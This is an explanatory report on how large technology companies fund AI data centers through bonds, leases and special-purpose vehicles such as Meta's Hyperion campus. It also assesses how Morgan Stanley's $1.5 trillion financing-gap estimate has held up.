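# Debt financing of AI data centers and the projected financing gap

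## Why did the big technology companies start borrowing to build AI data centers?

An AI data center is a building or campus of servers that train and run artificial intelligence models, with their power and cooling equipment. A handful of American companies, known as hyperscalers because they run cloud computing at the largest scale, build or rent most of the largest ones. They are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and, in many counts, Oracle. Until 2025 they paid for data centers mostly with cash from their businesses. Since then most of them have borrowed heavily, and the bank Morgan Stanley has estimated that about $1.5 trillion of projected spending will have to come from sources other than their own cash.

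The big technology companies started borrowing mainly because their spending grew much faster than their cash. The four largest, excluding Oracle, spent about $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. This explains Amazon's and Oracle's borrowing fairly well, but it explains Meta's less well, since Meta has more than $80 billion in cash and securities and still sells bonds. Microsoft has sold no bonds in 2026.

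### How a company pays for a data center

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A company's first source of money for it is operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before capex. What remains after capex is free cash flow, which the company can pay out to shareholders, use to repay debt or leave in the bank.

Amazon's quarter from July to September 2026 makes a good worked case. The business brought in about $42.4 billion of operating cash flow. Capex came to $75.9 billion, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of the company's earnings call. Free cash flow was therefore about minus $33.5 billion, in three months. (Fitzgerald gets a higher capex figure, $78.7 billion, because he also counts finance leases, which accounting rules treat as purchases on credit.)

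A company with a shortfall like that can spend its savings, sell new shares, or borrow by selling bonds. Bond buyers receive interest at stated intervals and get their money back on a set date, the maturity. They judge the price by the spread, the extra yield over government debt of the same maturity, and rely on rating agencies to judge the risk. Ratings from AAA down through the BBB range are investment grade, and BB and below are speculative grade (Koharki, 2026, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*). Traders call speculative-grade bonds high yield, or junk. A worse rating makes borrowing more expensive.

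The other way to borrow directly is to take a loan from a bank or from private credit, meaning investment funds and insurers that lend without a public bond sale. Alternatively, another company can borrow to build the data center and rent it to the technology company on a long lease. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes this as swapping upfront capital spending for many years of operating expenses. The technology company still owes the rent, but most of the debt is on the other company's books.

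### When capex overtook cash

Amazon (2026) reports cash flows over rolling 12-month periods, which makes the change easy to follow. Capex here is operating cash flow minus free cash flow, in billions of dollars.

| 12 months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as share of operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 58% | 47.7 |
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 67% | 38.2 |
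| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 89% | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 92% | 11.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | 105% | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 125% | −42.4 |

Amazon's operating cash flow grew by about half in the two years after September 2024, but its capex more than tripled. Capex overtook operating cash flow only recently. For calendar 2025, Amazon (2026) still had $11.2 billion left over after capex. In the middle of 2026, it reported a 12-month shortfall small enough to cover easily from savings, but one quarter later the shortfall was more than five times as large.

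The other companies followed at different speeds. Their results for the September quarter come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Oracle's figures are for the quarter that ended in August and come from Scott (2026), *Credit Markets Brand Oracle*. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Capex, latest quarter | Free cash flow, latest quarter | Capex as share of operating cash flow |
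|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 220 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 179% |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 122% |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |
| Microsoft | about 170 | 45.2, with finance leases | +18.6 | under 100% |
| Oracle | 90–95, in the year to May 2027 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123% |

Quarterly figures are noisy, and two of these need context. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up an inventory of its own AI chips for sale, both of which reduced its free cash flow in addition to data center spending. Without the fine, its free cash flow would still have been negative. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, but its free cash flow would have stayed positive even at the planned level.

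Advance payments from customers probably made Oracle's quarter look better than it should. The figures in its row imply $23.1 billion of operating cash flow on only $19.35 billion of revenue, and a company's operating cash flow can't normally exceed its revenue unless customers pay ahead.

The four largest companies still had positive combined free cash flow over the 12 months to September 2026, about $62 billion by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the September quarter alone, it was negative by about $26 billion.

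Forecasters expect the companies' cash flow to worsen before it recovers. 王 reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six companies (these five and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery by about 2029. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, forecasts a low of roughly minus $200 billion in 2027 and also expects cash flow to be positive again by 2029. Brill runs investment-grade bond portfolios at the fund manager Invesco, which may own some of this debt, so the forecast is not disinterested. It also depends on capex growth slowing, but so far Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

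### The bond sales

The big technology companies turned to the bond market in the autumn of 2025, before most of them had run short of cash. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September and Meta sold $30 billion in October. Alphabet then sold bonds in the United States and Europe, and Amazon followed with $15 billion in November. The hyperscalers' total for 2025 passed $100 billion, according to BIS, and most of it had a maturity of more than five years. Long maturities suit a building program that lasts several years, because the company doesn't have to return to lenders every few months and risk finding them no longer willing to lend.

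Lenders had reasons to be relaxed, at least at first. In January 2026, staff economists at the US Federal Reserve judged that most technology firms had low debt loads and room to borrow more (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). In February, Alphabet raised £1 billion (about $1.37 billion) by selling a bond that matures in 100 years. The sum is trivial next to Alphabet's capital spending, but buyers of the bond are betting that the company will survive for a century, which is longer than any data center will last.

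Brill's figures for 2026, up to late November, are far larger than those of the autumn before:

| Company | Dollar bonds, 2026 | Bonds in other currencies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | none listed |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none listed |
| Microsoft | none | none |

The Oracle figure seems to leave out $10 billion of notes that the company sold on November 2. None of the figures include debt that separate companies, such as Meta's Hyperion venture in Louisiana, took on to build data centers for the hyperscalers.

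Microsoft's positive free cash flow explains its absence from this borrowing, but its demand for computing capacity can still lead other companies to borrow. Microsoft gets some of that capacity from outside suppliers, whose late deliveries held down its capex, and suppliers of this kind often borrow to build.

### Why Oracle is a different case

Oracle needs the money for the same purpose as the others, but it started from a much weaker financial position. At the end of August 2026, it had about $156 billion of debt and $36 billion of cash, by Scott's figures. In the fiscal year to May 2026, it spent nearly $24 billion more than its operations brought in, and S&P thinks the deficit could widen to $42 billion the following year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

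Analysts usually compare debt loads by dividing debt by EBITDA, a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The rating agency Moody's puts Oracle's ratio above 4 after its own adjustments, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). For the hyperscalers as a group, Brill counts $365 billion of added debt since the end of 2024 against $323 billion of added yearly EBITDA, or a little over one dollar of new debt for each new dollar of earnings. That ratio is comfortable, but it makes companies that buy a lot of chips look stronger than they are, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation and chips wear out or become outdated within a few years.

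Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for around half of the $638 billion of contracted revenue that Oracle had yet to earn in the summer of 2026, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). Oracle has signed its own long-term commitments for buildings and equipment to serve those contracts, and it would still owe its suppliers and lenders in full if OpenAI paid late or paid less. Amazon and Alphabet have large AI customers too, but their retail and advertising businesses would still produce cash.

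On July 9, 2026, S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, with a stable outlook. Moody's rates it one notch higher, at Baa2, with a negative outlook, and cites the cost of the build-out, uncertain financing and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI. Fitch rates it BBB, equivalent to Baa2. For comparison, Quirke lists Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA.

S&P conceded that Oracle's current financial metrics are below investment grade. It kept the company's BBB- rating because it expects the AI contracts to produce cash from about their third year, and it wants to give Oracle time to prove it. Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, thinks even BBB- is too generous. Among other objections, he notes that S&P forecasts a 412% rise in Oracle's debt from 2022 to 2028 but only a 271% rise in its interest costs, which would require Oracle to borrow at falling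 rates as its finances deteriorate.

Timing and accounting may partly answer that. Debt taken on late in a year adds little interest that year, and American accounting rules count interest on unfinished construction as part of the asset's cost, so it does not show up as an expense right away. Still, Oracle's latest sale supports Koharki's argument. The $10 billion of notes from November 2 pay between 7% and 8.65% a year, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). That is $700 million to $865 million in annual interest.

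The spread was also wide. 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026) reports that Oracle's bankers opened at about 3.6 percentage points over US Treasuries for the 20-year notes, the longest in the sale. Investment-grade spreads in general were just under 0.8 points that month, according to Brill. The comparison is rough, because long bonds usually carry wider spreads and opening offers often come down before the final price, but those two factors probably don't explain the whole gap. Traders in credit default swaps, which insure against default, were also pricing Oracle like a junk-rated company.

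### Why borrow with money in the bank?

Meta could have covered its cash shortfall of about $2 billion in the September quarter dozens of times over without borrowing. Phillips (2026) notes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the company had over $82 billion in cash and marketable securities.

But $82 billion covers only about seven months of capex at Meta's 2026 pace, and a cash reserve is most useful when lenders are nervous. The companies have also committed to large future payments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A company with obligations that large has good reason to keep its cash and borrow while borrowing is easy.

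Companies could sell new shares instead of borrowing. Shares never have to be repaid, but issuing them leaves existing shareholders with a smaller percentage of the company. Oracle sold $10 billion of stock alongside its November notes and had to offer it 11.2% below the previous Friday's closing price. Interest on debt, by contrast, is a fixed cost that companies can generally deduct from taxable income, up to a limit.

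A hypothetical example shows how leasing can cost a financially strong company more than issuing bonds. Suppose the company wants a $10 billion campus and can sell bonds at 5.5%, so its interest would be $550 million a year. If a developer builds the campus instead, borrowing 80% of the cost at 6.5% and seeking a 12% return on the rest, the rent has to cover $520 million of interest and $240 million of profit. That is $760 million a year, not counting debt repayment or wear, or $210 million more than the bond interest. In exchange, the company avoids the upfront payment, reports less debt and may be able to leave when the lease ends. Leasing may not be cheaper for a company with a weak credit rating either, because the developer's lenders also consider the tenant's credit.

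Payments to shareholders also add to the need to borrow. Oracle's November prospectus allows the company to use the money it raises for capex, debt repayment, acquisitions, dividends and share buybacks. By Scott's figures, Oracle paid about $5.8 billion in dividends in a year when its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Because money is interchangeable, Oracle in effect borrowed to pay its dividend.

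The best argument for debt is probably timing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that it might be more convenient if the AI opportunity and its capex were spread over 25 years. A long bond comes close to that, because the company builds now and pays over decades from revenue that the data center helps to earn. This works well for buildings but less well for the equipment inside them. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the September quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to use for six years. A company that buys this equipment with a 20-year bond will have to replace it about three times before the debt falls due.

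## How was the $1.5 trillion financing gap estimated, and how has it held up?

In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers from 2025 to 2028, and that hyperscalers would pay $1.4 trillion of that with their own cash. The $1.5 trillion financing gap is the difference. Since then, hyperscalers have spent and borrowed much faster than the bank expected, so the figure is out of date and probably too low. The bank also predicted that lenders would have enough money, and that has mostly proved true, although weaker borrowers now get harsher terms.

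### How the sum works

*Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much power the data centers opening each year would need, then multiplied that by a cost per megawatt. For an AI data center in the United States, it assumed about $12 million per megawatt for land, building and cooling, and about $17 million per megawatt for chips and servers. At those rates, a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus would cost around $29 billion.

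This method put worldwide spending at $1.6 trillion for hardware and $1.3 trillion for buildings. Yearly spending would rise from $493 billion in 2025 to $920 billion in 2028. The total excludes new power supply, which would cost at least another $300 billion.

To estimate the hyperscalers' share, the team used forecasts from the bank's stock analysts, who expected the companies to spend almost $1.6 trillion on capex over the four years. The team assumed that $200 billion of this would come from bonds and the other $1.4 trillion from cash. It called the $1.4 trillion a "plug", meaning a number chosen to make the total add up.

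The rest of the money would come from several kinds of outside finance, including asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). These are bonds repaid from rents or from payments on property loans.

| Source of money, 2025–2028 | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash | $1.4 trillion | Forecast capex minus assumed bond sales |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | A judgment of how much technology companies would want to borrow |
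| ABS and CMBS | $150 billion | The share of new US capacity that owners would refinance this way |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 70% of the remaining $1.15 trillion |
| Private equity, venture capital, governments, banks and others | $350 billion | 30% of the remaining $1.15 trillion |

The 70/30 split has some basis, since data center lenders often advance 70% to 80% of a property's value. But the estimate applies this single ratio to more than a trillion dollars, and Patkar and colleagues say their projections involve "admittedly some guesswork". In a podcast the following month, *How Credit Markets Could Finance AI’s Trillion Dollar Gap*, Tirupattur and Patkar (2025) called the $350 billion a plug as well.

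It is easy to read the gap as money that the hyperscalers lacked, but the arithmetic doesn't support that reading. Subtracting $1.4 trillion from $2.9 trillion is the same as adding two things together:

- $1.3 trillion of spending that the bank never expected to be hyperscaler capex, such as data centers that developers build and rent out
- $200 billion of hyperscaler capex that the companies would choose to pay for with bonds

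On the bank's forecasts, the hyperscalers would have had about $700 billion left after paying for all their capex and returning $550 billion to shareholders. They could have issued no bonds, which would have made the gap $1.3 trillion. Issuing $400 billion of bonds would have made it $1.7 trillion. In either case, the amount left for private credit and other investors would still have been $1.15 trillion.

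Patkar and colleagues at the bank wrote that they did not expect a financing bottleneck, and that if anything credit markets had too many buyers and too few bonds. Insurers were taking in a lot of money from customers buying annuities (contracts that pay a retirement income) and needed safe, long-term investments to match. The team saw a sharp fall in interest rates as the main danger, because it would make annuities less attractive and leave insurers with less to lend.

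Morgan Stanley earns fees from this kind of borrowing and discloses in the report that it does and seeks business with the companies it covers. By mid-December 2025 it had led or co-led about $65 billion of bond deals for data centers and other AI investments since October, more than any other large US bank, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Climbs Debt Rankings as Go-To Bank for AI Bonanza* (2025). This business is a reason to be careful with the report's optimism about lenders and returns. However, its forecast for bonds turned out far too low, even though a bank in this position might be expected to exaggerate how much companies would borrow.

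In November 2025, JPMorgan strategists made a larger projection, putting the total cost at $5 trillion or more through 2030. They expected about $1.5 trillion to come from investment-grade bonds, $150 billion from loans and bonds of riskier companies, and $30 billion to $40 billion a year from securitization (ABS, CMBS and similar bonds). That left about $1.4 trillion for private credit and governments. JPMorgan's $1.5 trillion is a forecast of bond sales and matches Morgan Stanley's financing gap only by coincidence. The two banks disagreed most about investment-grade bonds, for which JPMorgan's forecast works out to $300 billion a year and Morgan Stanley's to $50 billion.

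### Spending and borrowing ran ahead

The four largest hyperscalers spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025 and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Those two years come to about 70% of the bank's four-year forecast of $1.6 trillion. If spending in 2027 merely matched 2026, their total would pass $1.6 trillion around August 2027.

The worldwide forecast looks too low as well. Patkar and colleagues expected total spending on data centers, including by governments and smaller companies, to be $664 billion in 2026, and these four companies alone plan to spend more than that. The comparison isn't exact, because company capex also covers things like Amazon's warehouses, and some counts add finance leases. The bank also assigns the whole cost of a data center to the year it opens, while companies report spending as they build. Still, these differences would have to be very large for the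 forecast to be right, because it also includes everyone else's spending.

The hyperscalers have also put in more of their own cash than the bank expected by this point, so higher capex doesn't by itself mean a larger gap. The relevant measure is how much financing has come from outside, and bond sales are the easiest part of that to check.

The $200 billion forecast was for dollar bonds from investment-grade technology companies over four years, on top of existing debt. Brill's company figures for 2026 add up to $158 billion in dollars and about $71 billion in other currencies. Adding the more than $100 billion that hyperscalers sold in 2025 brings the two-year total to roughly $330 billion. This total overstates new borrowing because some of the bonds replaced ones that had matured. The $365 billion rise in hyperscaler debt since the end of 2024 excludes such refinancing, but it covers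 all currencies and may include debt other than bonds. On either measure, borrowing has passed $200 billion with two years of the forecast period left.

The bank underestimated how willing the companies would be to borrow. Patkar and colleagues calculated that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could together add more than $500 billion of debt without losing their credit ratings. They assumed much less borrowing in their estimate because they thought shareholders would dislike heavy debt and companies would wait until AI revenue was clearer.

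As a check, they assumed that no technology company would go much above $85 billion of bonds in the main investment-grade index, about what AT&T and Comcast had. Amazon had $50.3 billion in July 2025, which left room for $34.8 billion more under that assumption. Amazon then sold $63 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 alone.

They also expected operating cash flow to keep covering capex, but by the September quarter of 2026 it no longer did for the four companies combined. Tirupattur and Patkar had warned that the estimate could be wrong in two ways. If AI revenue grew faster than expected, companies would sell more bonds. If revenue was uncertain and hyperscalers cut back, outside lenders would have to cover more of the total. Neither warning fits what happened very well, since earnings grew strongly and capex grew even faster.

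The Federal Reserve's broader count covers all debt tied to "advanced computing". The total for 2026 had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (2026). Such debt rose from under 6% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) projects that AI-linked borrowing will exceed $800 billion for the full year, which is about what the pace through October implies.

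Morgan Stanley's forecasts for bonds, ABS, CMBS and private credit total about $290 billion a year on average, less than half of the $680 billion the Fed counted in ten months. The Fed's category may well be wider than data centers, and new debt can include refinancing, but a difference this large is the best evidence that the $1.5 trillion estimate was too low. JPMorgan's bond forecast, which averages $300 billion a year, has held up better. Investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt in the Fed's count, or more than $340 billion, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in November 2026.

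The Fed's estimate of outstanding debt, more than $1.1 trillion, is incomplete because it covers only public debt, and the Fed says private deals make the full amount harder to measure. The estimate also excludes leases that haven't started and guarantees to other companies' lenders, which aren't debt in this sense.

### Turning rent into bonds

ABS and CMBS were the smallest item in Morgan Stanley's estimate, at about a tenth of the gap. They matter beyond their size because developers can use them to repay construction lenders, who can then lend again.

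A developer usually starts with a construction loan, which is expensive and lasts only a few years. Once the data center is running and a tenant is paying rent, the developer moves the property or its leases into a separate company. That company sells bonds to investors, uses the money to repay the construction loan, and pays the bondholders from the rent. Investors can choose between senior bonds, which get paid first, and junior bonds, which pay more interest but take losses first.

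ABS bonds are often backed by leases from several data centers with different tenants. CMBS bonds are backed by a mortgage, and Patkar and colleagues think they may suit a single large campus leased to one hyperscaler. Neither market had financed the chips by mid-2025, since tenants usually bring their own.

The developer gets a lower interest rate this way because investors mainly consider the tenant's credit. A private developer would probably get a junk rating on its own, but its tenant may be one of the safest borrowers. Data center ABS had cost issuers an average of about 5.5% a year since 2022, close to what investment-grade companies paid.

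Suppose a developer has a $700 million construction loan on a data center that earns $80 million a year after running costs. It replaces the loan with $700 million of asset-backed securities (ABS) at 5.5%. Annual interest is $38.5 million, which the data center's income covers about twice. But data center ABS generally do not pay down principal over their term, and these may need refinancing after about five years. If rates have risen to 8% by then, interest rises to $56 million, which the income still covers. But if the tenant is about to leave and local demand is weak, new investors may not lend $700 million at any reasonable rate.

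Morgan Stanley expected sales of these bonds to grow from $17 billion in 2025 to $27 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2028. Issuers sold about $12.2 billion in the first half of 2025, more than in all of 2024. At that pace, sales for the year would have reached about $24 billion, well over the forecast, though a few large deals can change a half-year figure in a market this small.

The forecast depends on developers still preferring these markets, and some have left. Aligned, a data center developer, sold $2.6 billion of asset-backed securities (ABS) between 2021 and 2023, then raised $12 billion elsewhere in January 2025, including $7 billion of debt.

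### What lenders charge

The buyer of a credit default swap (CDS) pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the company that owes the debt defaults. Since the fee has to compensate the seller for expected losses, traders can use it to roughly estimate the probability of default.

Credit default swaps on Oracle's debt became a popular way to bet on, or insure against, trouble in AI borrowing. Five-year protection cost less than 0.5% of the insured debt per year in the summer of 2025. By early December it cost about 1.25%, or $125,000 a year to insure $10 million.

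To convert the price, traders commonly assume that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default and lose the other 60%. The seller then breaks even if the yearly chance of default, multiplied by 60%, equals 1.25%:

1.25% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 2.1% a year

The chance of getting through five years without a default is 0.979 to the fifth power, or about 90%, so the price implied roughly a 10% chance that Oracle would default within five years. If lenders recovered only 20%, the same price would imply about an 8% chance.

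These figures are usually higher than the real probability, because sellers want to be paid for taking risk and some buyers pay extra to limit their exposure from loans to Oracle's data center developers. The overestimate can be large. The same conversion, applied to the opening spread of about 3.6 points on Oracle's 20-year notes, gives a 6% chance of default every year, or about 71% over the life of the notes. It is unlikely that anyone who believed this would have bought them.

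Changes in the price are more useful than its level, and by 2026 traders were pricing Oracle's swaps like those of a junk-rated company.

The wider bond market has stayed calm despite heavy borrowing. Yicai's summary of the Fed report puts corporate bond spreads below their long-run median, with investment-grade spreads little changed since the spring and high-yield spreads slightly wider. US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, nearly 30% more than a year earlier, according to figures that Brill cites.

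High government bond yields are part of the explanation. Investment-grade yields are near the top fifth of their range over the past decade, so an insurer that needs a certain income can get it even with a thin spread. Morgan Stanley's argument about insurers still looks reasonable on this evidence, and the collapse in rates that the bank worried about hasn't happened.

The strain shows up among riskier borrowers. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, had to make large concessions to investors to get financing in early autumn 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Meta's strong credit gives investors limited protection until the building is finished, because Meta may owe no rent if CleanSpark fails to deliver the data center.

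Brill says bond investors in general are similarly cautious and increasingly want completed projects, faster repayment of principal, stronger leases and more collateral. He is holding back money because he expects prices to fall further, which gives him an interest in tougher terms, but CleanSpark's deal suggests that investors are getting them.

Some of the funds that were expected to fill the gap are also under pressure. Business development companies, which raise money from investors and lend it mostly to midsize businesses, were still limiting withdrawals in the autumn of 2026, and more money was leaving them than coming in, according to Yicai. They are only one part of private credit, and insurers matter more for data centers. But Morgan Stanley expected private credit to provide more than half of the $1.5 trillion, and assumed investors would keep putting money in.

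## How does borrowing outside the technology companies' balance sheets work?

A technology company can rent a data center that another company borrows money to build. The borrower is usually a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own one project and borrow against it. As with bonds backed by rent, lenders rely mainly on the tenant's promise to pay. Critics say this promise is effectively debt, and they are mostly right about Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the best-known case. However, Meta has an option to leave that an ordinary borrower lacks.

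### Hyperion, step by step

In October 2025, Meta put land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta (2025) estimated that the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion to develop. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

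That budget leaves out the chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus needs about $5.6 billion of computing equipment. Hyperion is ten times that size, so its equipment could cost around $56 billion, twice as much as the campus itself.

Most of Blue Owl's share of the money is borrowed. An SPV called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% and mature in 2049. The bond manager Pimco was the main buyer, and BlackRock took more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of Blue Owl's stake at about $2.5 billion, which makes the project roughly 90% debt. Meta's own debt ratio at the end of 2025 was 25%, measured against the book value of its equity.

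Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion, although 80% of the development cost is only $21.6 billion. The extra borrowing probably covers interest until Meta starts paying rent in June 2029. Interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year, or about $6.5 billion up to that date, which would account for the difference.

The debt also gives a rough idea of the rent, since repaying $27.3 billion at 6.58% in twenty equal yearly payments would take about $2.5 billion a year, before any profit for the owners. According to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that draws on S&P's analysis, Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if construction runs late, in return for credits that it gets back gradually, and it must cover cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget. Lenders to CleanSpark's project for Meta had no such assurance.

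Meta has signed up for five four-year leases on the Hyperion campus and can leave all or part of it when a lease ends, in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. Hyperscalers normally commit for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Lenders who expect repayment over 20 years would not normally accept such early exits, so Meta added a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the campus is worth less than an agreed sum when Meta leaves.

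Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed value is $24 billion (a made-up figure). The venture puts the campus up for sale. Meta pays the $9 billion shortfall if the campus sells for $15 billion, and nothing if it sells for $26 billion. The guarantee is capped. It lasts for the first 16 years of operation, so it covers all four exit dates. If Meta stays past 2045, it has committed to the final lease, which ends when the bonds mature.

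Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta, and their price soon rose to about 110% of face value. On $27.3 billion of bonds, that gain is worth about $2.7 billion to the first buyers. High Yield Harry's *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* credits Pimco with "a tidy return". Beignet could evidently have borrowed more cheaply, and Meta will bear much of the extra cost through its rent.

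### Why isn't this on Meta's balance sheet?

American accounting rules require a company to include an SPV's debts in its own accounts if it both has power over the activities that matter most to the SPV's results and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Meta could clearly lose a lot on Hyperion, but it says it lacks that power.

This was a close judgment because Meta manages the construction and the property and is the only tenant. Its auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) points out that another auditor could decide a similar case differently, which makes Hyperion an unreliable template for other companies.

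Meta's balance sheet excludes Beignet's bonds, and for now Meta also records neither its lease nor a loss on its guarantee. A tenant puts a lease on its balance sheet only when the lease begins, which for Hyperion is 2029, and then only for the years the tenant is reasonably certain to stay. Meta would have to record a loss on a guarantee of this kind when payment is probable, and it says payment is not probable.

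Van Nieuwerburgh calls the accounting a form of regulatory arbitrage. He objects that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise, because Meta will either stay and pay rent or leave and owe on the guarantee. This slightly overstates the case, since Meta could leave in a strong market and owe nothing. But the option to leave is worth much less than it looks, because Meta is most likely to want to leave when demand for AI computing is weak, and then the campus would sell for less and the guarantee would cost more.

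The rating and the bidding war also suggest that lenders regard this as Meta's debt. The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* reports that the guarantee also protects Blue Owl, which is extraordinary for an investor that is supposed to take an owner's risk.

Meta's liability is limited, and its annual report for 2025 puts its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.95 billion. Hudson Labs' *Off Balance Sheet Special Purpose Vehicles at Meta, Micron and Others* says this includes Meta's $1.83 billion stake, its lease commitments, the money it still has to put in and the maximum guarantee payment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, puts the guarantee at $28 billion. Subtracting the guarantee and the stake leaves about $16 billion for rent and future funding. That is far too little for 20 years of rent, so the total appears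 to count rent only for the first four-year lease.

An analyst who thinks Hyperion is debt can therefore add it back. The arrangement isn't really hidden, but it is easy to miss because the usual debt ratios leave it out. Moody's complained in February 2026 that hyperscalers' disclosures "may not show the full picture" of their liabilities.

Meta's benefit from the deal is less clear. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Beignet's bonds cost at least one percentage point more than Meta's own would have, or over $5 billion in extra interest over their life. He thinks this is worth paying because investors value Meta as a software company and might value it less if it looked like an infrastructure company, but he gives no figure for that benefit. IFR doubts that Meta needed the deal, given how little debt it had. Meta sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds the same month without difficulty, which supports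 IFR's view. Meta says the deal gives it flexibility, but $5 billion is a high price for that because the guarantee removes most of the flexibility.

Leasing through separate vehicles is an old practice. Union Pacific does it for railroad equipment, and the drinks company Keurig Dr Pepper has 16 such leases with residual value guarantees. Regulators worry about the size of the AI deals and their links to other lenders. BIS economists call the arrangements "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work like debt but sit mostly outside company balance sheets. They note that banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles. Trouble could therefore spread if a vehicle can't refinance, private credit funds pull back, or many guarantees come due together.

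### When the tenant is weaker than Meta

Stargate is OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and other partners. At many of its sites, a developer borrows money to build the data center, Oracle rents the building and installs chips in it, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing power. The financing for one such project involved more than 30 banks, according to The Wall Street Journal.

The lenders' direct claim is on Oracle's rent. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on Hyperion and an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan, classes both as deals in which the bonds' credit quality follows the tenant's. The Michigan tenant is Oracle, which S&P rates one notch above junk and which relies heavily on OpenAI's payments.

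OpenAI has no public credit rating, so lenders want another company to back its payments even when Oracle isn't involved. In August 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or missed payments and failed to make them up. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years. It is nearly four times the size of Meta's guarantee at Hyperion.

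xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, used a vehicle for the chips themselves. The vehicle buys Nvidia chips with money from investors and lenders, then leases them to xAI. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion deal of this kind. A lender to Hyperion can hope to sell a building with a large power connection in 2033. A lender to this vehicle would have chips that are several generations old.

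CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips. One of the two ways it borrows is through chip-backed loans. It puts the chips and a customer's contract into a subsidiary, and the customer's payments go toward repaying the loan. In July 2025, for example, it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. Such contracts are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it.

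CoreWeave also sells high-yield bonds, which are a claim on the company as a whole. Bondholders get only what is left in those subsidiaries after the chip lenders are paid. CoreWeave had to offer 9.25% on $2 billion of these bonds in May 2025, compared with 6.58% for Hyperion a few months later.

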